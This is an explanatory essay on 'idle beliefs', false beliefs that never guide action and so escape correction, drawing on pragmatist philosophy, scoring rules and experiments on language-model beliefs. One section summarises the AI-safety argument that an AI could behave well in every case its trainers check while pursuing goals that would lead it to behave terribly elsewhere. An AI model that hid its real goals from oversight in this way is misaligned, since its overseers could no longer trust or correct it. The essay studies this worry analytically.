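# Idle beliefs: false beliefs that never guide action and so escape correction

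## What is an idle belief, and why might reality never correct it?

A belief is idle if its holder would have made all the same choices had the belief been different. Most people have many idle beliefs. For example, someone who thinks the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067 instead of 1066 buys the same groceries and catches the same trains as someone who knows the right date. None of their plans can fail because of the date, so no failed plan will reveal the mistake, and it may well last a lifetime.

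Pragmatist philosophers, and later decision theorists, have held that people discover a belief is false when acting on it disappoints them. Idle beliefs would be beyond correction if this were the only way to discover errors, but it may not be, since a surprise can correct people who had nothing at stake. The question has recently become practical because an influential argument about the dangers of advanced AI depends on the claim that the world corrects a machine's false beliefs but not its bad goals.

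### Beliefs, world models and feedback

Philosophers and cognitive scientists usually use "believe" to mean taking something to be true. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, beliefs form a single category because of the part they play in action. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Only a few of the vast number of things an adult believes can be at the front of the mind at any one time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). The rest are not necessarily idle, because a belief can guide action without being in anyone's thoughts. A person walking downstairs relies on every stair without thinking about it, and would walk differently if they believed one was rotten.

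Belief also comes in degrees, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* calls credences. They range from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true), so someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences, like all-or-nothing beliefs, can be idle.

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Its world model is whatever in the agent represents how its environment is and how that environment would respond to its actions. The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), found no consensus among AI researchers on what a world model is or what it should predict. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, chose a broad definition close to the one above and added that a world model need not capture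 every aspect of the environment. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) measures the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it enables. This measure is sensible for engineers, but it cannot detect an idle error, because the agent makes the same decisions with or without the error.

An agent acts on its world model through its policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Zhu writes a policy as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the task g and the history h of everything the agent has seen and done so far. More precisely, then, a belief is idle if swapping it for a different one, with everything else unchanged, would not change π at any history and task that the agent actually meets. The swap might still change π at some history the agent has not reached. If the agent later reaches that history, the belief begins to guide a choice,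 and that moment is called its activation.

A learner can find out that its world model is wrong through two kinds of feedback. It gets feedback from consequences when a choice turns out well or badly, and feedback from prediction when it observes something it didn't expect, whether or not any choice depended on the expectation. The same event often provides both. For example, a driver who turns into a street and finds it closed is both late and surprised. Language models get the two kinds at different stages of training. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next piece of text, and a poor guess about eel migration is penalised even if nobody will ever ask them about eels. Later, reinforcement learning gives them feedback from consequences by strengthening behaviour that earns reward.

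### The delivery robot

Suppose a wheeled robot delivers parcels around a town. Assume for now that a robot can have beliefs; the Stanford entry on belief describes an imaginary robot that stores a sentence giving the chemical formula for water and retrieves it when asked. Four of the delivery robot's beliefs are false.

| The robot believes | In fact | Would its choices differ if the belief did? | What comes back to it |
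|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge takes two minutes to cross | It takes six | Yes | A late arrival every day |
| The Moon is 38,400 km away | It is about 384,400 km away | No | Nothing from any delivery |
| A locked gate blocks the alley behind the station | The gate has stood open for months | Yes | Nothing, because it never tries the alley |
| The porch at number 9 keeps parcels dry | The porch leaks | Yes | Nothing, because it leaves before the rain |

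Only the belief about the Moon is idle.

The robot's belief about the bridge is the ordinary case, because daily use tests it. The robot allows two minutes for the bridge and arrives four minutes late. It gets both kinds of feedback at once, because its timetable fails and its predicted arrival time is wrong. Even a modestly capable learner will correct the belief within a week.

The robot's figure for the Moon came from a document with a digit missing, and the error doesn't affect its deliveries. The Stanford entry gives a similar human example, an American homebody's belief that there is at least one church in Nice. A belief's topic doesn't make it idle, since the same missing digit would wreck a lunar probe's mission if it were in the navigation computer. An idle belief gets no feedback from the consequences of actions, but feedback from prediction might still correct it. If the robot's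 makers also trained it to predict text, an astronomy page with the right figure would count against the error, even though no delivery depended on it.

In the alley case, by contrast, the robot has a self-protecting belief, a false belief that guides choice but steers its holder away from the actions that would expose it. The robot goes the long way round, which works as expected, so it never sees a sign that it is wrong. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this pattern the hot stove effect. Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, illustrate it with a weekly lecture series that is usually good. A newcomer who happens to hear a boring talk stops going and thinks for years that the series is boring. Someone who hears the one good talk in a dull series makes the opposite mistake, but goes back and soon learns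 better. Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the general rule that learners who pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad will correct their overestimates and keep their underestimates.

Rich and Gureckis also produced an effect of this kind in the laboratory. They had 101 people play beekeepers who met sixteen varieties of bee, a quarter of them dangerous, and chose each time whether to harvest honey or stay away. A harvest from friendly bees paid two cents, a sting cost ten, and staying away paid nothing. One group found out about a hive only by harvesting from it, while the other was also told what would have happened at the hives they avoided. The extra evidence helped. In a later test without feedback, the fully informed group chose correctly on 81.5% of trials, against 71.5% for the harvest-only group. Danger depended on a combination of two features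 of the bee, but the harvest-only group relied more on one feature alone and so avoided hives that would have paid them. They also estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, compared with the fully informed group's estimate of 28.2% and the true figure of 25%, though the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

A self-protecting belief can start without bad luck. Aesop's fox cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the fable in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their version, a rabbit could later fetch the grapes for next to nothing, but the fox still maintains that they are sour and refuses to pay. He therefore never tastes them and never finds out whether he was right.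 Inattention can also shield a false belief from evidence. In *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023) model people who have a mistaken picture of the world and neglect information that this picture makes seem irrelevant, and ask which of their errors can last.

With the leaking porch, the robot does act on its false belief, but it never observes the outcome. It has left by the time the parcel gets wet, and nobody complains. The same can happen to software agents. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), a paper on using language models to simulate the environments that such agents work in, gives the example of deleting a file, which can change a computer's state without producing any informative output. An agent that wrongly believes no other program needs the file can delete it, see nothing unusual, and carry on.

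The errors about the Moon, the alley and the porch are easy to confuse because they can all last indefinitely. They differ in what the robot would do the next morning if each were corrected. If it knew about the gate, it would take the alley. If it knew about the porch, it would ring the bell and wait. If it knew the distance to the Moon, it would deliver the same parcels by the same streets. An error's persistence is therefore poor evidence that it is harmless, since the mistake about the alley has made the robot's route worse every day.

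### Why AI safety researchers should care

In *AGI ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) lists several dozen reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least the breadth of human ability, will be lethal on the present course. Item 21, as numbered on the website of MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, is about what training can and cannot correct. Yudkowsky argues that questions about the world have close to one correct answer, and that a learner finds out when it gets them wrong: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Training then corrects the belief, or the faulty way of forming beliefs, and the correction fits easily with everything else the learner has got right.

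Observation does not correct an AI's goals the way it can correct its beliefs. Trainers can penalise bad behaviour they see, but an AI may behave well in every case they check while pursuing a goal that would make it behave terribly in other cases. No observation will reveal a mistake to the AI, because it need not be mistaken about anything. Yudkowsky concludes from this contrast that "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." Capabilities are what an AI can do, alignment is the match between its aims and those its makers intended, and to generalize is to carry over to situations unlike the ones in training. The fear is that an AI in new situations will remain skilled but stop behaving well. As a precedent, he cites human evolution, which selected only for leaving descendants but produced a species that can land on the Moon and does not treat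 leaving descendants as its purpose.

Soares gave his own version in 2022, writing that good capabilities form something like an "attractor well". Many kinds of training end up there because they all teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. The well doesn't determine what the AI is optimizing for, and no similarly strong pull draws that goal towards what people want.

In the companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares shorten the point to "Accuracy converges; steering does not." The claim about accuracy has some mathematical support. Suppose that training rewards a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what then happened, and that rain falls on eight days in ten. A forecaster who always gives rain a probability of 0.8 scores on average 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. One who always gives it 0.99 scores about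 −0.93, because it is penalized heavily on dry days. The best average score comes from stating the true probability, so good forecasters with the same information end up making similar forecasts. Being good at steering doesn't bring goals together in the same way, and two equally good generals may fight on opposite sides. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) dispute the wider case that Yudkowsky and Soares build on this, objecting in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that the book lacks the evidence its title would lead readers to expect.

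Idle beliefs challenge the safer-sounding half of Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals, the claim that reality corrects beliefs. Reality can correct a wrong belief only where the belief affects a choice or, according to item 21, a prediction. If reality corrects only the beliefs that an agent uses, then part of a capable AI's world model is in the same position as its goals are in Yudkowsky's account. Training left some belief there, nothing afterwards pushes it towards the right answer, and the AI performs equally well whatever the belief is. Such an AI might be a superb engineer whose beliefs were accurate wherever its work had tested them but could be almost anything elsewhere.

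Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, another page of the book's companion, that false beliefs are hard to maintain in a smart AI. Their example is an AI trained to believe that the Earth is flat. They expect the error to give way as the AI gets better at thinking, because the Earth's roundness shows in how ships look on the horizon, in the orbits of the planets, and in the shadows Eratosthenes used to calculate the circumference. They add that skill at prediction does not come from "a giant table of disconnected facts". But few beliefs are connected to as many other facts as the shape of the Earth is, and a wrong digit in the population of some village in 1840 is connected to hardly any.

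Even for people, it is unsettled how closely beliefs are connected. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes two rival models. In one, all of a person's beliefs form a single web, and a change to any belief can alter the whole web. In the other, people store beliefs in separate fragments, and someone can revise a belief in one fragment without revising logically related beliefs in another.

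It remains unclear how much of a capable AI's world model is wrong in ways that nothing would ever correct, and whether these errors matter for safety or only concern things the AI never has reason to use.

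## Is a belief that guides no action still a belief?

The delivery robot's figure for the Moon does not affect its deliveries. A strict pragmatist might conclude that the robot has no belief about the Moon, only some stored digits, and so has nothing false to correct. The philosophers who first tied belief to action sometimes wrote as though they agreed. Whether idle beliefs exist depends on how they connected belief to action.

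### Belief as readiness to act

David Hume and others took a belief to be an especially vivid idea, which made believing a conscious episode. Engel (2005), in *Belief as a Disposition to Act*, traces the alternative view, that a belief is a readiness to act, to the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1859 that "belief has no meaning except in reference to our actions". The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce learned of Bain's definition of belief, as what a person is prepared to act on, in a discussion club where a fellow member kept urging it. Peirce later said that pragmatism was little more than a corollary of that definition.

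In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877), Peirce described inquiry as a struggle that starts with the irritation of doubt and ends when the inquirer settles on a belief. He thought of a settled belief as a habit that its holder is content with until some surprise disturbs it. "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878) added the rule that we work out what an idea means by considering the practical effects its object could conceivably have. To call something hard, for instance, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it.

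Peirce then imagined a diamond that forms inside soft cotton and burns up before anything else touches it. In 1878 he thought that whether to call it hard was only a question of how to arrange our language. He later took this back and insisted that the diamond was hard because it would have resisted scratching. An idle belief is much like the diamond, since no event ever tests it.

By 1902 Peirce was explaining belief in terms of what the believer would do. Someone who believes that fire is dangerous, he wrote, will imagine jumping back when they imagine a fire breaking out beside them, and the habit they form in imagination will affect what they do in a real fire. Engel contrasts this view with that of William James, the other founder of pragmatism, who he says judged a thought by its actual consequences. The difference matters for idle beliefs, which have no actual consequences for choice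 but may have many possible ones.

Peirce distinguished believing a proposition from merely accepting it. In 1898 he said that full belief is willingness to act on a proposition in a vital crisis. He held that pure science has nothing to do with action, so the propositions scientists accept are "opinions at most". By that standard, much of what an astronomer accepts about distant galaxies would not count as belief.

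The philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey used the connection between belief and action to measure belief. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* emphasises that he demanded a purely psychological method, since saying that someone ought to believe a thing to degree 2/3 means little until we know what believing it to that degree would be. In "Truth and Probability" (1926), Ramsey measured belief through bets. Someone who will risk up to £3 to win £1 on tomorrow being dry has a credence of 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75, that it will be.

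His "Facts and Propositions" (1927), which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* grew out of reading Peirce and Bertrand Russell, contains a much simpler believer. A chicken has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and now leaves such caterpillars alone. Ramsey was willing to say that it believes they are poisonous. Engel sets out the chicken's options as a decision table:

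| | The caterpillar is poisonous | The caterpillar is edible |
|---|---|---|
| The chicken eats it | Upset stomach | Good dinner |
| The chicken leaves it | No upset stomach | Missed dinner |

Leaving the caterpillar alone is useful if it is poisonous and a waste if it isn't. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful if and only if *p* is true might be called a belief that *p*. Taken literally, this identifies the belief with the actions, so a chicken that never met another caterpillar would have no belief about caterpillars, and the robot would have no belief about the Moon. But Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey explicitly set aside beliefs that people express in words, which would include almost everything anybody believes about the Moon.

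### Russell's objection and Ramsey's reply

In *The Analysis of Mind* (1921), Russell argues against defining a belief as whatever has the power to cause voluntary movements. He objects that people often believe things while sitting still. Someone may recall a piece of history they have been reading, and believe it, without moving. Russell admits that any belief may influence action. He imagines being invited to become King of Georgia and going to buy a train ticket there. At the last moment he remembers what happened to Charles I and leaves without the ticket. But he replies that such incidents are too rare to be what believing in Charles I's execution consists of.

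He also made a more theoretical argument that belief must be something more than its effects. Suppose one person believes that there will be an egg for breakfast and another merely considers the possibility. If only the believer goes to the table, their states of mind must already have differed, because identical states would have had the same effects.

Ramsey answered the first objection in "Truth and Probability". He said that a belief need not actually lead to action, as long as it would in suitable circumstances, just as a lump of arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if nobody ever does.

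On this reply, a belief may never actually guide action, but there are always circumstances in which it would. The robot's figure for the Moon's distance would affect what it did if a passer-by offered it a bet on the distance or an engineer put it in charge of a lunar probe. Russell's visit to the ticket office activates a belief in this sense, because a belief about an execution in 1649 starts to guide a choice about a train. Ramsey's way of measuring belief through bets also makes an idle belief guide action, because a person who accepts a bet has made a choice that depends on the belief.

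Testing for a belief by asking what the believer would do has another problem, because the belief may change as soon as it matters. Engel describes someone who believes that spiders are awful but changes their mind the moment they meet one. Similarly, if the robot were put in charge of a lunar probe, it might first look up the distance and replace its old figure before that figure had guided any action. Asking what the robot would do if the distance mattered would then miss the false belief, although the wrong figure had been in its memory all along. Russell's second argument helps because it suggests that a belief could be an inner state that exists before anything triggers it, just as arsenic would kill because of its chemistry, which it has whether or not anyone eats it.

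Galen Strawson has argued that there could be creatures whose beliefs would not affect their behaviour in any circumstances. Engel grants that a belief might exist without any readiness to act, but he finds it unbelievable that a belief could neither cause nor be caused by any of its holder's other mental states. He therefore prefers a broader version of Ramsey's account, in which a belief's role includes the inferences it supports. This version allows for idle beliefs, since the robot could use its Moon figure to work out how long moonlight takes to arrive even if no choice ever depended on the answer.

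Even philosophers who tie belief closely to behaviour seem willing to count idle beliefs as beliefs. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) argues that sincerely agreeing with a claim is not enough for believing it. His example is Daniel, a graduate student who insists that low-wage workers deserve as much respect as professors but is condescending when he meets them. Schwitzgebel puts Daniel somewhere between believing and not believing. Yet one of his examples of a straightforward belief is the reader's belief that Confucius lived in ancient China, which few readers can ever have acted on. The two cases are compatible because Daniel's conduct counts against the belief he professes, while nothing most people do counts for or against a belief about where Confucius lived.

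### What makes an unused belief about anything?

If the chicken's state is a belief, something must make it a belief about poison and not, say, about the colour green. A belief's content is what it represents as being the case. In "Success Semantics" (1990), J. T. Whyte extended Ramsey's remark about the chicken into a general theory of content. *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions* restates his principle that a belief's truth condition is the state of affairs that would be sufficient for the success of any action the belief and a desire would together cause. Here, an action succeeds if it fulfils that desire.

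The word "any" is important because a single outcome cannot settle what a belief is about. Engel notes that leaving an umbrella at home is a mistake for someone who wants to stay dry but not for someone who wants to dance in the rain. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees success whatever the believer wants.

Success usually depends on several beliefs at once, a point close to W. V. Quine's about how evidence bears on beliefs. Someone who wants cookies relies on beliefs about which cupboard they are in and where that cupboard is. Nanay describes the standard way to separate the contributions of such beliefs, which resembles solving simultaneous equations. The belief that the cookies are in the cupboard also helps to guide other actions, such as sending a child to fetch them or hiding them from a guest. Each action relies on a different set of other beliefs, and the content of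 the cookie belief is what it contributes to the success of all these actions.

Whyte's principle is about the actions a belief *would* cause, so it can apply to a belief that has never caused any. Suppose the robot wanted to catch a radio echo from the Moon. With its false figure of 38,400 km, it would listen about 0.26 seconds after sending the signal, the time a radio wave needs to travel that distance and back. This would succeed if the figure were right, but the real echo takes about 2.6 seconds. The idle belief is therefore about the Moon's distance, and it is false, even if the robot never owns a transmitter. Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, also read the theory as taking truth conditions from the actions beliefs would lead to, and not just from the actions people actually perform.

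They also restrict it to all-or-nothing beliefs. A person with a credence of 0.5 in rain may stay at home to avoid the risk of a wet picnic, and the success of staying at home doesn't depend on whether it rains. Dokic and Engel answer that a belief must have a content before anyone can give it a degree.

Robert Brandom made the best-known objection in 1994. He argued that success requires more than the absence of false beliefs, because "ignorance is no less a threat than error". Someone whose beliefs about a glass of water are all true will still fail to pick it up if, unknown to them, it is glued to the table. John Perry makes a similar point about gravity. On the Moon, the movement that normally brings a drink to one's mouth could send it over one's face, but it is unrealistic to suppose that everyone who picks up a glass on Earth has a belief about the strength of gravity. If true beliefs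 do not guarantee success, philosophers cannot read a belief's truth condition off the conditions for success.

Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay thinks this fails however Whyte defines the extra belief. If people need the belief in order to act, then it probably doesn't exist, since a person can reach for a glass without any belief about whether it is glued down. If it is whatever further belief would guarantee success if true, then the theory is true by definition and explains nothing.

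Dokic and Engel defend the principle differently. They say that most of the beliefs in question are implicit, meaning that the person hasn't formed them but would be justified in forming them based on the action itself. Someone who lifts a glass, for example, is then in a position to know that it wasn't glued down. This is plausible when someone has acted, but it helps less with a belief that nobody has acted on. The robot cannot learn what might have gone wrong from an imagined attempt to catch an echo, so the background knowledge has to be as hypothetical as the action. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) still considered the problems of success semantics unsolved.

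In his own proposal, Nanay keeps the link between content and success only for what he calls pragmatic representations, the mental states that immediately precede and guide a movement. When someone reaches for a cup, such a state represents the properties of the cup that matter for picking it up. Nanay says that these states are not beliefs, and that how other mental states get their content is an entirely different question. His theory therefore gives an idle belief no content, but allows it to get content in some other way.

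An idle belief may get its content from ideas that the believer uses in action. The robot uses numbers and kilometres every day, and its deliveries go wrong if it misuses them. It could combine these well-tested ideas into a claim about the Moon that it never uses. This seems a better answer than saying that the belief has no content until someone acts on it. If the robot took charge of a lunar probe and missed, the natural explanation would be that it already had the distance wrong. That explanation would fail if the digits had meant nothing until the launch. A system with no action-guiding states at all could not get content for its beliefs in this way.

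A realist will say that a belief can be true or false whether or not anyone uses it. At noon on some day in the Jurassic, the number of living brontosauruses was either odd or even. Anyone who believes it was even is right or wrong, although nobody will ever find out or has any reason to care. Millgram (2024) describes how such lost details of the distant past troubled the pragmatists, who took truth to be what people can rationally establish. The problem came up again in an exchange between Hilary Putnam and Hartry Field, after Putnam had turned to pragmatism.

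Ramsey can agree with the realist, because he never defined truth as usefulness. According to Engel, Ramsey held that "it is true that *p*" means no more than "*p*". On that view, the belief that the number was even is true if the number was even, whether or not anyone acts on it.

The brontosaurus example is harder for success semantics, which needs an action that would succeed only if the number of brontosauruses was even. A bet wouldn't work, because nobody could ever settle it. Someone could want to answer correctly, and saying "even" would fulfil that desire if the number was even, whether or not they ever found out. But a desire to be right about brontosauruses is already a desire about brontosauruses, so the explanation assumes the kind of content it was supposed to explain. The borrowed answer avoids this circle, since people learn to count and to tell odd from even on things they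 can handle.

### Do language models act on what they believe?

A language model acts mainly by producing text, so researchers can create Ramsey's suitable circumstances simply by asking it something. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, interpreted as the model's credence, could predict a range of its answers about one question. They used three subjects: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Each subject had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. Three of the prompts were differently worded questions about how likely something was, and the other thirteen were requests for a decision.

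Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. In one prompt, the model was supposed to act if the probability was above 1/3. In another, a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and in another, the model could take a bet that would win two points or lose one. For a credence of *z*, the bet is worth 2*z* − (1 − *z*) points on average, which is positive only when *z* is above 1/3. A model that acts on its credence should therefore respond to all three prompts alike.

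Smolin and Wilder assumed that a model becomes steadily more likely to choose "yes" as its credence rises:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), with β > 0

Here logit(*z*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), and each decision prompt has its own α and β. They inferred *z* from the model's probability answers and used it to predict decisions in cases they had held back, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, roughly the share of pairs of cases predicted in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models did much worse. For the best models, asking for a probability gave more than 90% of the predictive power of using all the other answers. Weaker models also tended to set different thresholds for the same choice, often requiring a higher credence before betting,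 but the strongest model hardly did this.

These results fit Ramsey's reply well. A stranger's kidneys had no bearing on anything the model did until a prompt made them matter, and a single credence then accounted for most of its choices. But the prompts always posed the relevant question and asked for a one-off decision, whereas an agent at work has to notice for itself that one of its beliefs is relevant.

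It is also unclear how much of the credence existed before the model was asked. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked for probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Such a model may have no settled credence on a question it hasn't been asked, only a range of credences it could reach.

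Over longer tasks the link between belief and action looks weaker. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, placed gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, in a nine-by-nine text maze where it had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They recorded 200 runs with 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from the numbers inside the network, and inferred from its moves how much it valued each possible position. The belief-action gap is how much value the model lost by not making the best move given its beliefs. The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 when it reasoned first. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and chose that direction anyway.

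Okcu and colleagues also came close to testing directly whether a belief was idle. Editing internal signals during the model's reasoning gave them only limited control over its move, but inserting reasoning text from a different decision did redirect it. If changing what a model represents about a wall leaves its move unchanged, that belief is idle just when it should matter, even if it is true. However, the edits may have missed the signals that the model uses. The inferred values also predicted only 29.2% of moves correctly before reasoning and 45.2% after, when guessing among four directions would get about 25%. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from the estimates rather than the model.

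Poor measurement can make the gap between what a model says and what it does look much larger than it is. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play poker and compared the decisions they stated with the moves they made. A program that looked for the decision in their free-text reasoning found a mismatch in 26.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's readable decisions and 22.0% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's. But the program often picked out a move that the model had considered and then rejected. When Wang instead used decisions that the models had stated on a separate labelled line, the mismatch fell to 0.7% and 1.8%.

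Wang did find a gap one step earlier, between a model's reasoning and the decision it stated. In one hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 42% and the chance it needed at 16.7%. It correctly repeated a rule that told it to raise, then decided to call, citing the hand's "marginal strength". About a third of the errors Wang could interpret were of this kind, and in 99.5% of these Haiku was more cautious than its own rule. An instruction to apply the rule mechanically cut such lapses from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. Haiku's attitude to the rule closely resembles Daniel's attitude to low-wage workers, and Schwitzgebel's "in between" seems to describe it better than belief or disbelief.

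## When does an error in a belief cost anything?

Smolin and Wilder's bet is worth taking at any credence above 1/3, so a model with a credence of 0.4 and a model with a credence of 0.9 should both take it, and both then win or lose the same points. If the evidence supports 0.4, the second model is badly overconfident, but its overconfidence doesn't lower its score on this bet. How much someone loses from an error in a credence depends on the choices they face, and decision theorists can say exactly how.

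### One choice

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, begins with Alice, who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her outcomes have these values for her:

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the umbrella | −1 | −2 |
| She leaves it at home | −4 | 0 |

If Alice's credence in rain is *x*, taking the umbrella is worth −*x* − 2(1 − *x*) = *x* − 2 on average, and leaving it is worth −4*x*. Taking it is better when *x* is above 2/5. How far above or below 2/5 her credence is makes no difference to her day.

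Alice loses at least 1 when it rains, whatever she does, so Levinstein subtracts that loss. Her mistakes then lose her 3 if she gets wet and 2 if she carries the umbrella when it stays dry. He calls the sum of these losses, 5, the stakes of the choice. The two losses are 3/5 and 2/5 of the stakes.

Any choice between two options can take this form if one option is better when some proposition is true and the other is better when it is false. Let *q* be the threshold, which for Alice is 2/5. An agent loses *q* by acting on a falsehood and 1 − *q* by failing to act on a truth, both multiplied by the stakes. With credence *x*, she expects to lose (1 − *x*)*q* by acting and *x*(1 − *q*) by not acting, so acting has the smaller expected loss exactly when *x* is greater than *q*. Levinstein assumes that the act doesn't affect whether the proposition is true, and that the agent doesn't care about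 her beliefs for their own sake.

### Many choices

Alice's credence in rain will also guide other choices, such as whether to buy baseball tickets or cancel a picnic, and each has its own threshold and stakes. Levinstein gives every threshold a weight, *m*(*q*), which is how likely Alice is to face a choice with that threshold multiplied by the stakes she expects it to have. If it rains, she goes wrong on the choices whose thresholds are above her credence, because she held back when she should have acted. Her total loss is

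*g*₁(*x*) = ∫ₓ¹ (1 − *q*) *m*(*q*) d*q*

If it stays dry, she goes wrong on the choices whose thresholds are below her credence, and loses

*g*₀(*x*) = ∫₀ˣ *q* *m*(*q*) d*q*

The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that these two formulas always give a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to each credence, depending on whether the proposition is true or false. The rule is proper if an agent never expects another credence to get a lower penalty than its own, and strictly proper if the agent expects every other credence to get a higher one. The formulas give a strictly proper rule when every interval of thresholds has positive weight.

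Schervish also proved the converse, that every proper scoring rule corresponds to some set of weights, leaving aside a few extreme cases. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth rules. An agent with credence *t* must expect the smallest penalty from *t* itself, so the slope of its expected penalty is zero at that point:

*t* *g*₁′(*t*) + (1 − *t*) *g*₀′(*t*) = 0

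It follows that *g*₀′(*t*)/*t* = −*g*₁′(*t*)/(1 − *t*). This common value is *m*(*t*), the weight on threshold *t*. So any proper measure of accuracy amounts to a list of choices and their stakes, even if its inventor didn't intend it to have anything to do with action.

If all thresholds have a weight of 1, the integrals equal (1 − *x*)²/2 when the proposition is true and *x*²/2 when it is false. Each is half the Brier score, a measure weather forecasters use that squares the distance between the credence and the truth. Levinstein describes a bet that produces the full Brier score. A ticket pays $2 if the proposition is true, and someone picks its price at random between $0 and $2.

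Other weights produce other familiar scoring rules. For example, 1/(*q*(1 − *q*)), which is largest near 0 and 1, produces the logarithmic score. Levinstein thinks this weight roughly suits his credence that his house will burn down in the next year, because he would pay a good deal for insurance at 0.01 but not at 0.0001. The fit is imperfect because he would act the same way at one in a million as at one in ten million, but the logarithmic score still treats those credences differently.

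### Errors that consequences cannot detect

Suppose the delivery robot decides each morning whether to fit a rain cover over its parcels. A needless cover costs 0.2 and a wet load costs 0.8, so it should fit the cover whenever its credence in rain is above 0.2. Nothing else it does depends on the weather. All the weight is then on a single threshold, and the losses look very different from those under equal weighting:

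| Credence in rain | Equal weights: loss if it rains | Equal weights: loss if dry | Threshold 0.2 only: loss if it rains | Threshold 0.2 only: loss if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.045 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0 | 0.2 |

The bottom two rows have the same entries on the right. If it rains on three days in ten, a robot with the correct credence of 0.3 fits the cover every morning and wastes it on seven days in ten, losing 0.14 a day on average. A robot that is 95% sure of rain every morning does the same and loses the same amount. However many years they work, nobody could tell from their losses which robot is right about the weather. The second robot could still discover its error by comparing its forecasts with the sky, but it would be learning from its predictions rather than from the consequences of its actions.

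*Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* gives a formula for the expected loss from an error in credence. If the right credence is *p* and the agent's credence is *x*, the expected loss is the integral of |*p* − *q*| *m*(*q*) over the thresholds between *x* and *p*. An error therefore causes no expected loss if no threshold lies between the agent's credence and the right one. The robot has no threshold between 0.3 and 0.95. If its owners now let it hire a covered van on days when its credence in rain is above 0.6, with the same stakes, the overconfident robot will hire one every day and lose an extra 0.3 a day, which is the distance from 0.3 to 0.6.

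So whether a belief is idle depends on the set of choices. Before the van, the difference between 0.3 and 0.95 was idle, but the robot's belief about rain was not entirely idle, since at 0.1 it would have left the cover off. The robot's figure for the Moon is more thoroughly idle, because no threshold affects its choices and it could be certain of any figure without any harm.

Idleness also comes in degrees. A threshold may lie between the wrong credence and the right one but carry very little weight, because the choice will probably never come up or because little is at stake. Levinstein compares the weights of different propositions when he scores all of an agent's beliefs together. Alice is far more likely to face a bet on rain than on whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand, so her credence in rain counts for more in her total score.

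He admits that it isn't always clear which belief a choice is a bet on. If Alice would also take her umbrella for snow, her choice is a bet on rain or snow. If she would leave it at home in a drizzle, it is a bet on something narrower than rain. He tentatively suggests using the finest distinctions the agent can make. With a coarser description, we might miscount idle beliefs by treating a tested belief about downpours and an untested one about drizzle as a single well-tested belief.

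The weights in Levinstein's account also reflect the choices Alice *expects* to face, and are zero only where she is certain that no such choice will come up. Whether a belief is idle depends on the choices its holder *actually* faces, so the weights don't always show which beliefs are idle. A cautious agent may put some weight on thresholds it never meets, and the robot may put no weight on the Moon's distance the day before an engineer gives it a lunar probe.

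### The value of checking

An agent could look for its errors instead of waiting for them to cause harm. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the value of information, which is how much the agent expects learning something to improve its choice. The best-known result, from a 1967 paper by the statistician I. J. Good, is that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the choice.

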